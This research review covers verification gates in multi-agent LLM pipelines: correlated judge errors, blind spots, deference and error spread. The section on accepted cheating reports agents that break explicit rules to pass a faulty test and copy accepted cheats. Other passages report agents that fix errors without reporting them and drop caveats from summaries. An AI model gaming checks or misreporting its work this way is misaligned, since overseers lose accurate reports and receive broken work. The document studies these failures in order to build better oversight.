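Builders often respond to unreliable judges by adding more of them. How much this helps depends on the correlation between their errors. Score each judge 1 on items it gets wrong and 0 on items it gets right, and suppose that each score has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' scores have correlation $\rho$. The average of $n$ judges' scores then has variance

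$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent judges, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The formula that Batra and colleagues used for three debaters is a special case of $n_{\text{eff}} = n/(1 + (n - 1)\rho)$, where $n$ is the number of judges or debaters, $\rho$ is the correlation between them, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the equivalent number of independent ones. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99, independent judges. As $n$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$, so no number of judges with this correlation is equivalent to more than 2.3 independent ones.

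The correlation of 0.44 is a measured value. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models choose the better of two answers to each of 1,000 questions. The models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli also gave them three language tests, two of which ask whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On these tests, the nine judges were worth between 2.18 and 2.48 independent votes.

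On the main language test, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely above the best single judge at 71.8%. Nine judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94% if their errors had been independent. On the test with pairs of answers, the panel scored 92.7%, below the best judge's 95.5%, although nobody can identify the best judge without an answer key.

Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main test, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the items they agreed on. A person who skips every item on which the judges agree would miss these errors.

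Having the judges reason step by step made the problem slightly worse, raising the correlation from 0.391 to 0.456. Judges from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than judges from different developers (about 0.44 against 0.39), and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

The language tests probably make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Many of their items are ambiguous, and the "right" label is whatever most of 100 people chose, so if models share a use of a word like "contradiction" that differs from people's, that counts as a shared error. Ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same items. But the test with pairs of answers has definite labels and gave a similar result for the models. Kohli did not test code review, where the correlation could be different.

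The effective number describes how much the average vote varies. It doesn't measure how often every judge is wrong at once, which matters more when work has to pass several gates. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time and no two judges' errors are correlated. If their errors are fully independent, all three fail together on 12.5% of items. But with the same error rates and pairwise correlations, they could all fail on 25% of items, if either one or three judges are wrong on every item, or never all fail, if either zero or two are.

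*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Pairwise correlations among the models had predicted about 2%. No vote or other way of choosing among their answers could therefore be right on more than 94.8% of the problems. Because the estimate rests on only 17 problems, the true rate of shared failure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

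### Why each extra gate catches less

Each independent gate multiplies the odds that work is right by the same factor. Aksu (2026) proves this rule in general form in *Odds Law*. Han keeps most of this theory but lets the false-accept rate vary between wrong fixes.

Suppose 250 of the shop's 500 wrong fixes contain obvious bugs, which each gate accepts 10% of the time, and the other 250 contain subtle bugs, which each gate accepts 50% of the time. The average is still 30%, so the reviewer again accepts 150 wrong fixes, but 125 of them have subtle bugs and only 25 have obvious ones. The approver accepts 65 of those 150, or 43%, and a third gate would accept about 48% of the 65. The rate rises even though each gate's accuracy on each kind of bug stays the same, because the earlier gates reject most of the obvious bugs and leave mostly subtle ones.

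In general, let $\alpha$ be the probability that a gate accepts a particular wrong fix. If the gates judge that fix independently, it passes $k$ gates with probability $\alpha^k$. Averaging over all the wrong fixes gives the share of wrong work that passes all $k$ gates:

$$m_k = \mathbb{E}[\alpha^k]$$

This average is known as the $k$-th moment of $\alpha$. If a share $p$ of the work is right at the start, and the gates accept all right work, then the share that is right after $k$ gates is

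$$r_k = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,m_k}$$

If $\alpha$ were the same for every wrong fix, $m_k$ would be $\alpha^k$, as it is for independent gates. When $\alpha$ varies, more wrong fixes pass two or more gates than if the gates were independent. For two gates, $m_2 = \bar\alpha^2 + \text{Var}(\alpha)$, where $\bar\alpha$ is the average, so the excess equals the variance of $\alpha$. In the shop, $m_2$ is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13, so 65 of the 500 wrong fixes pass both gates, instead of the 45 that would pass if the gates were independent.

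The false-accept rate of gate $k+1$ on the errors that reach it is $m_{k+1}/m_k$. This ratio rises with every gate unless $\alpha$ is the same for all errors, so each gate multiplies the odds by less than the previous one.

Han describes how much $\alpha$ varies by the correlation between two gates' verdicts on the same wrong item:

$$\rho_v = \frac{\text{Var}(\alpha)}{\bar\alpha\,(1-\bar\alpha)}$$

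This correlation is 0 if every error is equally likely to pass, and 1 if each error either always passes or never does. It covers only wrong work, so it isn't interchangeable with Kohli's correlation, which covers all items.

Han's main example starts with half of the work correct, an average false-accept rate of 30% and a $\rho_v$ of 0.3. The values of $\alpha$ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The last column of the table comes from Han's formula for the moments.

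| Gates | Share right if gates are independent | Share right if gates are correlated | Correlated case: share of remaining errors the last gate accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

After five gates, a builder who assumes independence expects about one in 400 wrong fixes to be released. The correlated gates release one in 21, about 20 times as many. After ten gates, the builder underestimates the failure rate by a factor of about 3,000. The failure rates are the same after one gate, so measuring a single gate's average false-accept rate, however precisely, doesn't reveal the correlation.

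Each additional independent gate cuts the number of wrong fixes that get through to 30% of what it was. In Han's example, however, that number eventually falls in proportion to $k^{-1.63}$, where $k$ is the number of gates, so the builder has to double the number of gates to get about the same reduction.

### A ceiling that no number of gates can pass

In the table, every error has some chance of being caught, so enough gates would still bring the share of right work as close to 100% as the builder liked. A true blind spot limits that share. Suppose a tenth of the shop's 500 wrong fixes are ones that no gate ever catches. Those 50 pass however many gates there are. Even if the gates catch the other 450 and never reject a right fix, the shop releases 500 right fixes and 50 wrong ones, so at most 90.9% of the released fixes are right.

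If the gates never catch a share $c$ of the wrong work, the ceiling is

$$r_\infty = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,c}$$

The whole stack of gates can multiply the odds that a fix is right by at most $1/c$, which is 10 when $c$ is one tenth. The ceiling is then 98.9% for an author that is right 90% of the time and 52.6% for one that is right 10% of the time. Just two independent gates, each with a 30% false-accept rate, would multiply the odds by 11.1. Han recommends adding checks that fail on different errors, because more checks of the same kind can't raise the ceiling.

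### When extra checks do harm

The calculations so far assume that gates accept all correct work, but real gates reject some of it. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) cites a test in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs and rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

Rejecting correct work can lower the quality of the released work as well as the amount. Suppose each gate accepts each of the 500 correct fixes with 90% probability, and always accepts the 50 wrong fixes in its blind spot. After 22 gates, about 49 correct fixes and all 50 wrong ones remain. An extra gate raises the share of correct fixes only if it accepts the remaining correct fixes at a higher rate than the remaining wrong ones.

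Han gives an example where the chances of a gate accepting right work and wrong work both vary between items. The average gate accepts 67% of right work and 30% of wrong work. The share of accepted work that is right rises from 69.0% after one gate to 78.7% after five, then falls to 75.1% after ten and 62.3% after twenty. The fifth gate raises the share very slightly because it accepts 75.0% of the right work that reaches it and 74.2% of the wrong work. The sixth lowers it because it accepts 76.5% of the right work and 77.7% of the wrong work. In the long run, the outcome depends on whether right work that nearly always passes is less common than wrong work that nearly always passes.

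A builder would probably notice the lost work well before this point. Han's formulas imply that only 18% of the correct work in this example passes five gates, and about 1% passes twenty.

Han suggests that if the author keeps trying until something passes, rejecting right work only causes delay. That doesn't follow from the model, because each rejected right answer leads to a new attempt, which may be wrong and still pass. If the attempts are independent, the answer that finally passes is exactly as likely to be right as any other accepted answer, so wrongful rejections still lower the quality of the result.

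Repeated attempts can also hit the same fault in the checker. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had a small model attempt each of about 25,000 mathematics problems eight times, and checked the answers with ordinary code. The checker's errors on the eight attempts had a correlation of 0.53, so eight checks were worth 1.70 independent ones. Differences in problem difficulty may explain part of this correlation. But a checker that rejects a right answer because it can't read a square root, for example, will probably reject the next right answer to that problem too.

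Majority votes can do harm in another way, because adding judges makes the verdict most judges favor more likely to win, even when it is wrong. Suppose half of all wrong answers convince 70% of judges and the other half convince none. One randomly chosen judge accepts 35% of the wrong answers, but the majority of a very large panel accepts 50%. Suppose also that one judge accepts 80% of right answers and the large panel accepts 90%. Wrong acceptances then grow by a larger factor than right ones, so if half of all answers are right, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 69.6% to 64.3%.

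Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that this comparison of factors decides whether extra votes help or harm when the system can draw many candidate answers. With real LLM judges, the condition for harm held on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, but not on a set of hard science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. With eight independent judges that each accepted half of all wrong answers, that share would be only 14%.

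### Finding out how large a blind spot is

Han's figures come from calculations and simulations. In one test, Han generated artificial verdicts with a known correlation, fitted the theory to eight verdicts per item, and predicted that the share correct after five gates would be 95.4%. The true share was 95.3%. This shows that the method gives accurate results when its assumptions hold. Han had not yet measured $\rho_v$ for a real author and verifier.

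The main assumption is that, for any given wrong item, all gates have the same chance of accepting it and decide independently. That is reasonable for repeated calls to one model, and perhaps for closely related models, but not for a mixture of very different checks, where each check would need its own acceptance rate for each error. The beta distribution is mostly a convenience, and a different curve with the same average and the same $\rho_v$ would give different results after many gates. Iyengar's results with judges are evidence that some wrong answers are much more convincing than others, but not that Han's curve is right.

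A builder can easily estimate the correlation by collecting outputs from the author that another source has shown to be wrong, then getting two verdicts on each. If a single verdict accepts 30% of them and both verdicts accept 15.3%, the variance of $\alpha$ is $0.153 - 0.3^2 = 0.063$, and $\rho_v$ is $0.063/(0.3 \times 0.7) = 0.3$.

The ceiling is much harder to estimate. Han simulated one checker that always missed the same tenth of the errors, and another that caught those errors 3% of the time. The first has a ceiling of 90.9% and the second has none, but their data were almost identical with five verdicts per item. It took 50 verdicts per item to tell them apart.

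Ordinary monitoring doesn't reveal the blind spot, because it relies on the same check. Rajput and colleagues ran a system in which a small model answered mathematics questions, GPT-4o-mini verified the answers, and a stronger model replaced the rejected ones. They also retrained the small model on the replacements, which made it worse. The verifier's estimate of the error rate among delivered answers stayed at about 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The estimate could not include errors that the verifier had itself accepted. These results come from a single training run, but the gap was already large before the retraining began.

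Testing a reviewer on planted bugs can be misleading too. Farrag gave six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, short Python and Java programs, some with planted bugs. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. A gate with these rates multiplies the odds that accepted code is correct by about 96, while the best of the ten reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* multiplied them by only 1.2. The two studies used very different tasks, so who made the errors can't explain the whole gap. But a builder who tested a reviewer only on bugs like Farrag's could conclude that one gate was enough, and would learn nothing about the mistakes the pipeline's own author tends to make.

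## How errors travel through a pipeline, and whether the failures compound

Deference, overconfidence and shared blind spots each weaken a single check, and in a pipeline they might also make one another worse. Suppose an author agent writes a bad fix and confidently says it works. The reviewer defers to that confidence and accepts the fix. The approver takes the two agents' agreement as evidence that the fix is correct, and approves it too. Since no agent has objected, nothing prompts a person to look, and the team releases the bug with two approvals on record.

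### An illustration of the cost

The numbers here are invented to show how the argument works. As before, the shop has 500 right fixes and 500 wrong ones, and each gate accepts every right fix and 30% of the wrong ones. Now suppose that when the approver would have objected to a fix the reviewer accepted, it drops the objection half the time. Its false-accept rate on those fixes rises to

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$$

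The reviewer lets through 150 wrong fixes and the approver lets through about 98 of those, so 83.7% of released fixes are right, compared with 91.7% if the approver were independent. A later agent that treated the two approvals as independent would still expect 91.7%. The shop also gets fewer warnings if it calls in a person whenever the approver disagrees with the reviewer. An independent approver would flag 105 of the 150 wrong fixes, but this one flags about 53.

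Overconfidence can do its damage a step earlier. Suppose the author's assurances raise the reviewer's false-accept rate from 30% to 45%.

| Failure present | Reviewer's false-accept rate | Approver's false-accept rate | Wrong fixes released | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 30% | 45 | 91.7% |
| Overconfident author | 45% | 30% | 68 | 88.1% |
| Deferential approver | 30% | 65% | 98 | 83.7% |
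| Both | 45% | 65% | 146 | 77.4% |

With both failures, the two gates do barely better than one ordinary gate, which would reach 76.9%. This can happen even if the failures don't influence each other, because work has to pass both gates and the effects of the failures multiply. In a stronger version of the argument, confident wording also makes the approver defer more. If the approver dropped 80% of its objections instead of half, the share of correct work would fall to 72.1%, and the second gate would not make up for the damage done at the first.

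### How a false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a false claim as something like an infection. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ relies on the claim in round $t$. Then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j\in N(i)}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of agents whose output agent $i$ reads, $\beta$ is the chance that one agent relying on the claim passes it to a reader in a given round, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the claim. The product is the probability that nobody passes it on. If $\beta$ is 0.37, an agent that reads three others who all rely on the claim has a 75% chance of adopting it in the next round.

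The model predicts growth from a small start when $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$. Here $A$ is the matrix recording which agents read which, and $\rho(A)$ is its spectral radius, which is larger when outputs circulate more among the agents. It is $n-1$ for $n$ agents that all read one another, and zero in a strict one-way chain, where nothing returns to an earlier agent. The criterion is therefore of little use for simple pipelines, in which a claim can travel from the first agent to the last without circulating. Xie, Zhu and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic.

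Xie, Zhu and colleagues tested six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems by putting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, even though some of these systems included reviewers or quality-assurance agents. In chains, the claim spread one agent at a time. In systems built around a hub, it spread to all the workers once the hub had adopted it. The researchers fitted their model to a different set of runs, which compared four basic layouts. In those runs, $\beta$ was 0.92 for the chain, and $\delta$ was at most 0.025 for any layout, so agents almost never dropped the claim once they had it.

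How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two frameworks where a hub agent coordinates the workers, an error that began at the hub reached 100% of agents, while one that began with a worker reached 15.9% in one framework and 9.7% in the other. The hub can therefore keep a worker's mistake from reaching most agents.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time, but their evidence is weak. Contaminated work grew from 1.0 rounds when they intervened at step 2 to 3.9 rounds when they intervened at step 6. This measure counts the contaminated work produced before the intervention, so it would grow with delay even if late corrections were as easy as early ones.

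The near-total spread may be partly because the claim was a notice about a data source, which is hard to refute from general knowledge, and because the first agent received it as an instruction. In a separate test, false claims rarely reached the final output when worded plainly, but usually did when presented as authoritative or urgent. This lends some support to the first step of the compounding argument, although sounding official is different from stating a high probability of being right.

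### What supervising agents do with reports

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested eight recent models in roles that involve making decisions based on other people's material. In one role, the models acted as judges and read arguments from US Supreme Court cases in which one side's lawyer misstated a procedural fact. The case record contained the correct fact. Only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings repeated the error, which is strong evidence against the idea that agents accept whatever they are told. However, the models may have remembered some of these cases instead of checking the record.

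An agent can avoid an error without reporting it. With ordinary instructions, only 9% of rulings explicitly corrected the lawyer. This rose to 25% when the instructions listed the judge's duties. If each agent in a pipeline works around a mistake without reporting it, nobody has a reason to investigate where it came from.

Agents did worse when they had to weigh opinions. In the second role, an agent acting as an area chair at a machine-learning conference read a paper, four reviews and the authors' reply, then recommended whether to accept the paper. A second agent, the program chair, read the same material and the recommendation, then made the final decision. Three vague reviews argued against the decision the paper had actually received, and one detailed review argued for it. The program chair sided with the vague majority in 48% of decisions, from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3.

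Only part of that is deference. When the models saw only the paper, they disagreed with the real outcome 31% of the time, so the reviews added about 17 percentage points. The increase was zero for Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3. In a smaller test with four models and 30 papers, the program chair was also more likely to follow larger majorities: it followed a two-to-one majority 28% of the time, a three-to-one majority 53% and a four-to-one majority 62%. This supports the step in which agents treat agreement as evidence.

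The program chair also matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. It may have copied the area chair, but both agents ran on the same model and read the same material, so they might have agreed just as often without the recommendation. Either way, the program chair's decision added almost nothing to the area chair's recommendation.

The third role shows how a claim can become overconfident in a pipeline even when its author was careful. A committee chair wrote a report from witnesses' evidence, and two of the witnesses had each attached two limitations to their main claim, such as a small sample or a narrow scope. When the chair cited such a claim, it left out both limitations 47% of the time. In the shop, an author agent might write that a fix works but was tested on only one type of payment. If the reviewer tells the approver only that the fix works, the approver receives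 a more confident claim than the evidence supports.

The 47% is a rough figure. Three people who checked a sample often disagreed about what counted as a lost limitation, and their own rates ranged from 14% to 85%. Spelling out the chair's duties reduced the measured loss to 33%. In the conference task, similar instructions reduced the rate of following the majority from 48% to 28%. They also brought the usual trade-off of general scepticism, lowering agreement from 99% to 91% when a detailed majority supported the real outcome.

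### When accepted cheating changes later work

The gate formula treats the share of work that is right before the gate as fixed. But if agents learn from what a gate accepts, one false acceptance can make later work worse. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited agents from tailoring code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. But an automatic check accepted any code that passed, so agents could get bad work accepted by breaking the rule. Exploiting a flaw in how work is graded is called reward hacking.

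When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat in a shared record. That comparison exaggerates how much the cheating spread, because the team instructions also included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. In a better comparison, only the number of accepted cheats in the record changed. With none, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 44% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 17% and GPT-4.1 9%. With one, the rates rose to 96%, 58% and 86%.

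Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a false-accept rate of 0.6%, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The rejected work was still in the record, where they could learn from it how to pass a test that honest code could not pass. Reversing an acceptance did not stop the copying either. When the record included a line stating that an audit had overturned the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

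Xie, Zhu and colleagues found something similar with false claims. They built a software layer that splits messages into separate claims, checks them and returns contradicted ones for rewriting. In its strictest mode, the layer kept the planted claim out of the final output in about 94% of runs. When it still checked claims but no longer blocked or reversed them, later agents could go on using them, and it kept the planted claim out in only 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no protection.

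Early objections worked better than late ones in Vaid's experiments. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already labelled as accepted. Vaid also placed one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Over three rounds, cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% without warnings, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted them.

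Agents carried the habit of cheating over to new problems mainly within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

These results show more about what agents do than what they believe, because the agents had read the rule and most of them probably did not mistake the cheat for a correct solution. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and 14 of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so some models do escalate problems. This may not be consistent across Anthropic's models, however, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

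### What 17.2 and 4.4 measure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google and MIT, compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and structure. It reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and that teams with a central coordinator limit this to 4.4. These figures look like direct measurements of compounding.

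Kim, Gu and colleagues define the factor as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures between agents, and estimate it from the tokens in records of the runs. A single agent scores 1. Neither figure measures how much more often a team gets the final answer wrong. Single agents already failed 53.4% of the tasks, so no team could have failed more than 1.9 times as often.

For final answers, the study uses a separate ratio, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and reports a value of roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Ratios calculated from the average success rates are similar or smaller.

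| Structure | Amplification factor from run records | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Agents debating one another | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |

"Independent" here means that the agents worked in parallel and the system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The agents did not act as a series of separate reviewers, and none passed an error to another. The same study reports a coordination failure rate of 0% for these agents, which is hard to reconcile with a factor of 17.2 for work caused by coordination failures. The factor also did not significantly predict performance once the analysis included other features of the teams (p = 0.658).

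The study gives some evidence that a coordinator can catch mistakes. Answers left out earlier information in 8.3% of cases with a coordinator, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. But coordinated teams solved no more tasks overall than single agents and took almost four times as many turns. Coordination raised success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, but lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2% on a planning task in the game Minecraft. All the models are more than a year old, so these averages may be different today.

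### Chains that remove errors

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors decreased, rather than grew, as text passed from one agent to the next. Two or three agents wrote in turn about topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, each seeing everything the earlier agents had written. The researchers split the answers into separate claims and scored them from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less support from reference facts and an AI judge. In 250 three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Overall, 54.6% of the claims they traced from one agent to the next were corrected or became better supported, and only 7.3% became worse.

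Accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, possibly because later agents removed good material along with bad. About 15% of the traced claims were right but disappeared or were "corrected". An answer can have fewer unsupported claims simply because it claims less, which is of limited use to someone who needs the missing facts.

The size of the fall is also doubtful. Each model's average score exactly matches the score for one position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. Llama may have made fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3 regardless of what it had read.

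A follow-up that changed the order of the models helps to separate the two explanations. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it went first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last, depending on the order of the other two. Because the model was the same, this drop of 0.08 to 0.09, a little over half of the original 0.15, suggests that some of the improvement does come from reading and revising earlier answers. Part of this could come from having another attempt, since the score also fell, to 0.371, when one model revised its own work.

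Unlike a gate, the agents in this study could rewrite what they received. Still, the result is strong evidence against any claim that errors always grow along a chain.

The conflicting findings make more sense if an error's spread depends on how much the next agent can check. Most errors failed to survive when the topic was photosynthesis, which models know a good deal about, and when the judge had the correct procedural fact in the record. The notice about a data source gave later agents much less to check, and it spread almost everywhere. This explanation is tentative because the studies differ in many other ways. If it is right, the shop's approver is most at risk when the reviewer reports something the approver can't see for itself, such as a test the reviewer says it ran.

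### Do deference and overconfidence make each other worse?

None of these five studies varies deference and overconfidence together. They support several steps of the compounding argument, such as caveats disappearing and majorities swaying a decision, but don't measure what happens when a deferential checker reviews an overconfident author's work. The multiplication in the shop example is sound if both failures occur at the assumed rates. The stronger claim, that each failure increases the other, is still mostly a plausible guess.

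An experiment could test this fairly directly. Researchers would give agents the same right and wrong fixes, attach either a measured or an overconfident note from the author, and either show the approver the reviewer's verdict or hide it. They would then count the wrong fixes that both the reviewer and the approver accept in each of the four conditions. With the rates in the table above, about 146 wrong fixes out of 500 would mean the two effects multiply, while a count well above that would mean they amplify each other. Researchers would also need to count the right fixes that are rejected, because an approver that became suspicious of every confident note might stop more bugs by rejecting good work.

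## Independent checks: fresh context, different models and protected dissent

Hiding the reviewer's verdict makes the approver more independent in only one respect. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of independence: context, time, structure and model. A builder can combine any of them with information restriction, which withholds material that could bias the verification agent.

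| Kind of independence | What it means | Failure it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The agent has not seen the conversation that produced the work | Deference to the author's reasoning | Blind spots shared with the author |
| Time | The agent has no memory of reviewing the work before | Attachment to its own earlier verdict | Errors it misses every time |
| Structure | The agent is not the author's subordinate | Deference to rank | Shared blind spots |
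| Model | The agent runs on a different model from the author | Blind spots specific to the author's model | Deference, and errors common to many models |
| Information restriction | The agent does not see other verdicts or similar material | Deference to peers | Shared blind spots, and errors that only the missing material would reveal |

None of the five makes an agent better calibrated. Withholding the author's confident note stops the reviewer from adopting that confidence, but a reviewer with fresh context and a different company's model can still be 90% confident that a broken fix works.

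### What a fresh reviewer cannot see

Starting a new session is the easiest way to make a review somewhat independent, but it can leave the reviewer without information about what the work was supposed to do. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, measured this loss. The name comes from a Google method in which one agent (the elephant) drafts a design over a long conversation and a fresh agent (the goldfish) reviews the result. Farrag planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents. Every reviewer was a fresh session of Anthropic's Opus model, but some received a scripted drafting conversation, presented as their own earlier exchange.

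| Planted defect | Found with the conversation | Found with the document alone |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed decision is missing from the design | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| The design contradicts a requirement stated only in the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| The defect is visible in the document itself | 87.5% | 88.4% |

In one document, the developer had asked for pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design said five minutes. A fresh reader sees a clear, consistent design and has nothing to object to. (The 0.2% is low by construction, because Farrag discarded planted contradictions that a reader could spot without the conversation.)

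Reading the conversation made almost no difference to whether reviewers caught the visible defects, so it doesn't seem to have biased them towards approval. But the conversation recorded what the developer wanted, not an author's argument that the finished design was right, and the reviewers had not written the design themselves. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about deference to a confident author. A sensible compromise is to give the reviewer the agreed requirements but withhold the author's assurances and other agents' verdicts. Farrag suggests a short record of decisions for this purpose but did not test one.

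By contrast, *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes giving reviewers the author agent's trajectory, the record of its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. It argues that the code change alone leaves some of a reviewer's questions unanswered. A trajectory mixes evidence, such as test output, with the author agent's case for the change, and a builder could give reviewers only the evidence.

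### Does a second model find more errors?

Song tested the different kinds of independence on 30 artifacts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten were pieces of code, ten were technical tutorials and ten were presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. The reviewers were Opus itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of the ten review conditions had 90 sessions, 900 in total.

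The table shows precision (the share of reported problems that matched a planted error), recall (the share of planted errors that the review found) and F1, which combines the two and is high only when both are. Reporting a real defect that was not planted lowers precision, so all the scores are probably too low.

| Reviewer | Sees the original request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
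| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Opus, new session | No | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Opus, original session | Yes | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Opus, as a sub-agent in a new session | Yes | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
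| Opus, second pass in the same session | Yes | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Only the second pass differed significantly from the Opus review in a new session, so asking a model to look again in the same conversation seems a bad way to get another check. Reviewing in a new session scored just 1.5 points higher than reviewing in the original one, a difference that could easily be chance. Withholding the request raised F1 for the two Gemini models by 2.2 and 3.0 points and lowered it for GPT-5.4 by 0.2, but Song did not test whether these differences were significant.

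Pairs of reviews differed more clearly. In the first run, the Opus review in a new session found 56 of the 150 planted errors and the GPT-5.4 review found 64. Both reviews found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two Opus reviews in separate new sessions together found 64, or 42.7%. The difference is 14 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). All of these reviewers saw only the artifact.

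Different models still missed many of the same errors. If the misses had been independent, the mixed pair would have found 64.1% of the errors ($1-(1-0.373)(1-0.427)$) instead of 56.7%. Adding a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the number of errors found from 85 to 87.

### Model difference or reviewer ability?

Replacing the second Opus review with one by GPT-5.4 brings in a different model, but GPT-5.4 may also be a better reviewer. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as two Opus reviews together. Opus's results also varied, from 56 errors in its first run to only 37 and 29 in the other two, so the second Opus review in the pair was weak.

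The fairer test compares the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 artifacts with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference is 4.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so mixing models may have no benefit. The data support using the best available reviewer twice as well as they support getting a second opinion from another company's model, which a builder who saw only the first comparison could miss. Researchers could separate these explanations by also testing artifacts written by GPT-5.4. If the benefit comes from using a different model, Opus should then become the more useful second reviewer.

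A different model may lack the author's blind spot, but it still has to be good enough to recognise the error. Gemini 2.5 Flash found only 20% to 24% of the errors, and its F1 was no higher than that of Opus reviewing its own work in the original session. Outside reviewers can also raise false alarms because of gaps in their own knowledge. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 9.4% of outside reviewers' false alarms to such gaps, and most of these were claims that a feature or tool the author had used did not exist.

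The best reviewer may also depend on the kind of work. With the same prompt, Opus scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 29.8%) but lower on tutorials (24.5% against 40.7%). Song tested only ten artifacts of each kind and gives no confidence intervals. Still, the online shop, which reviews code, should not assume that the outside model is better.

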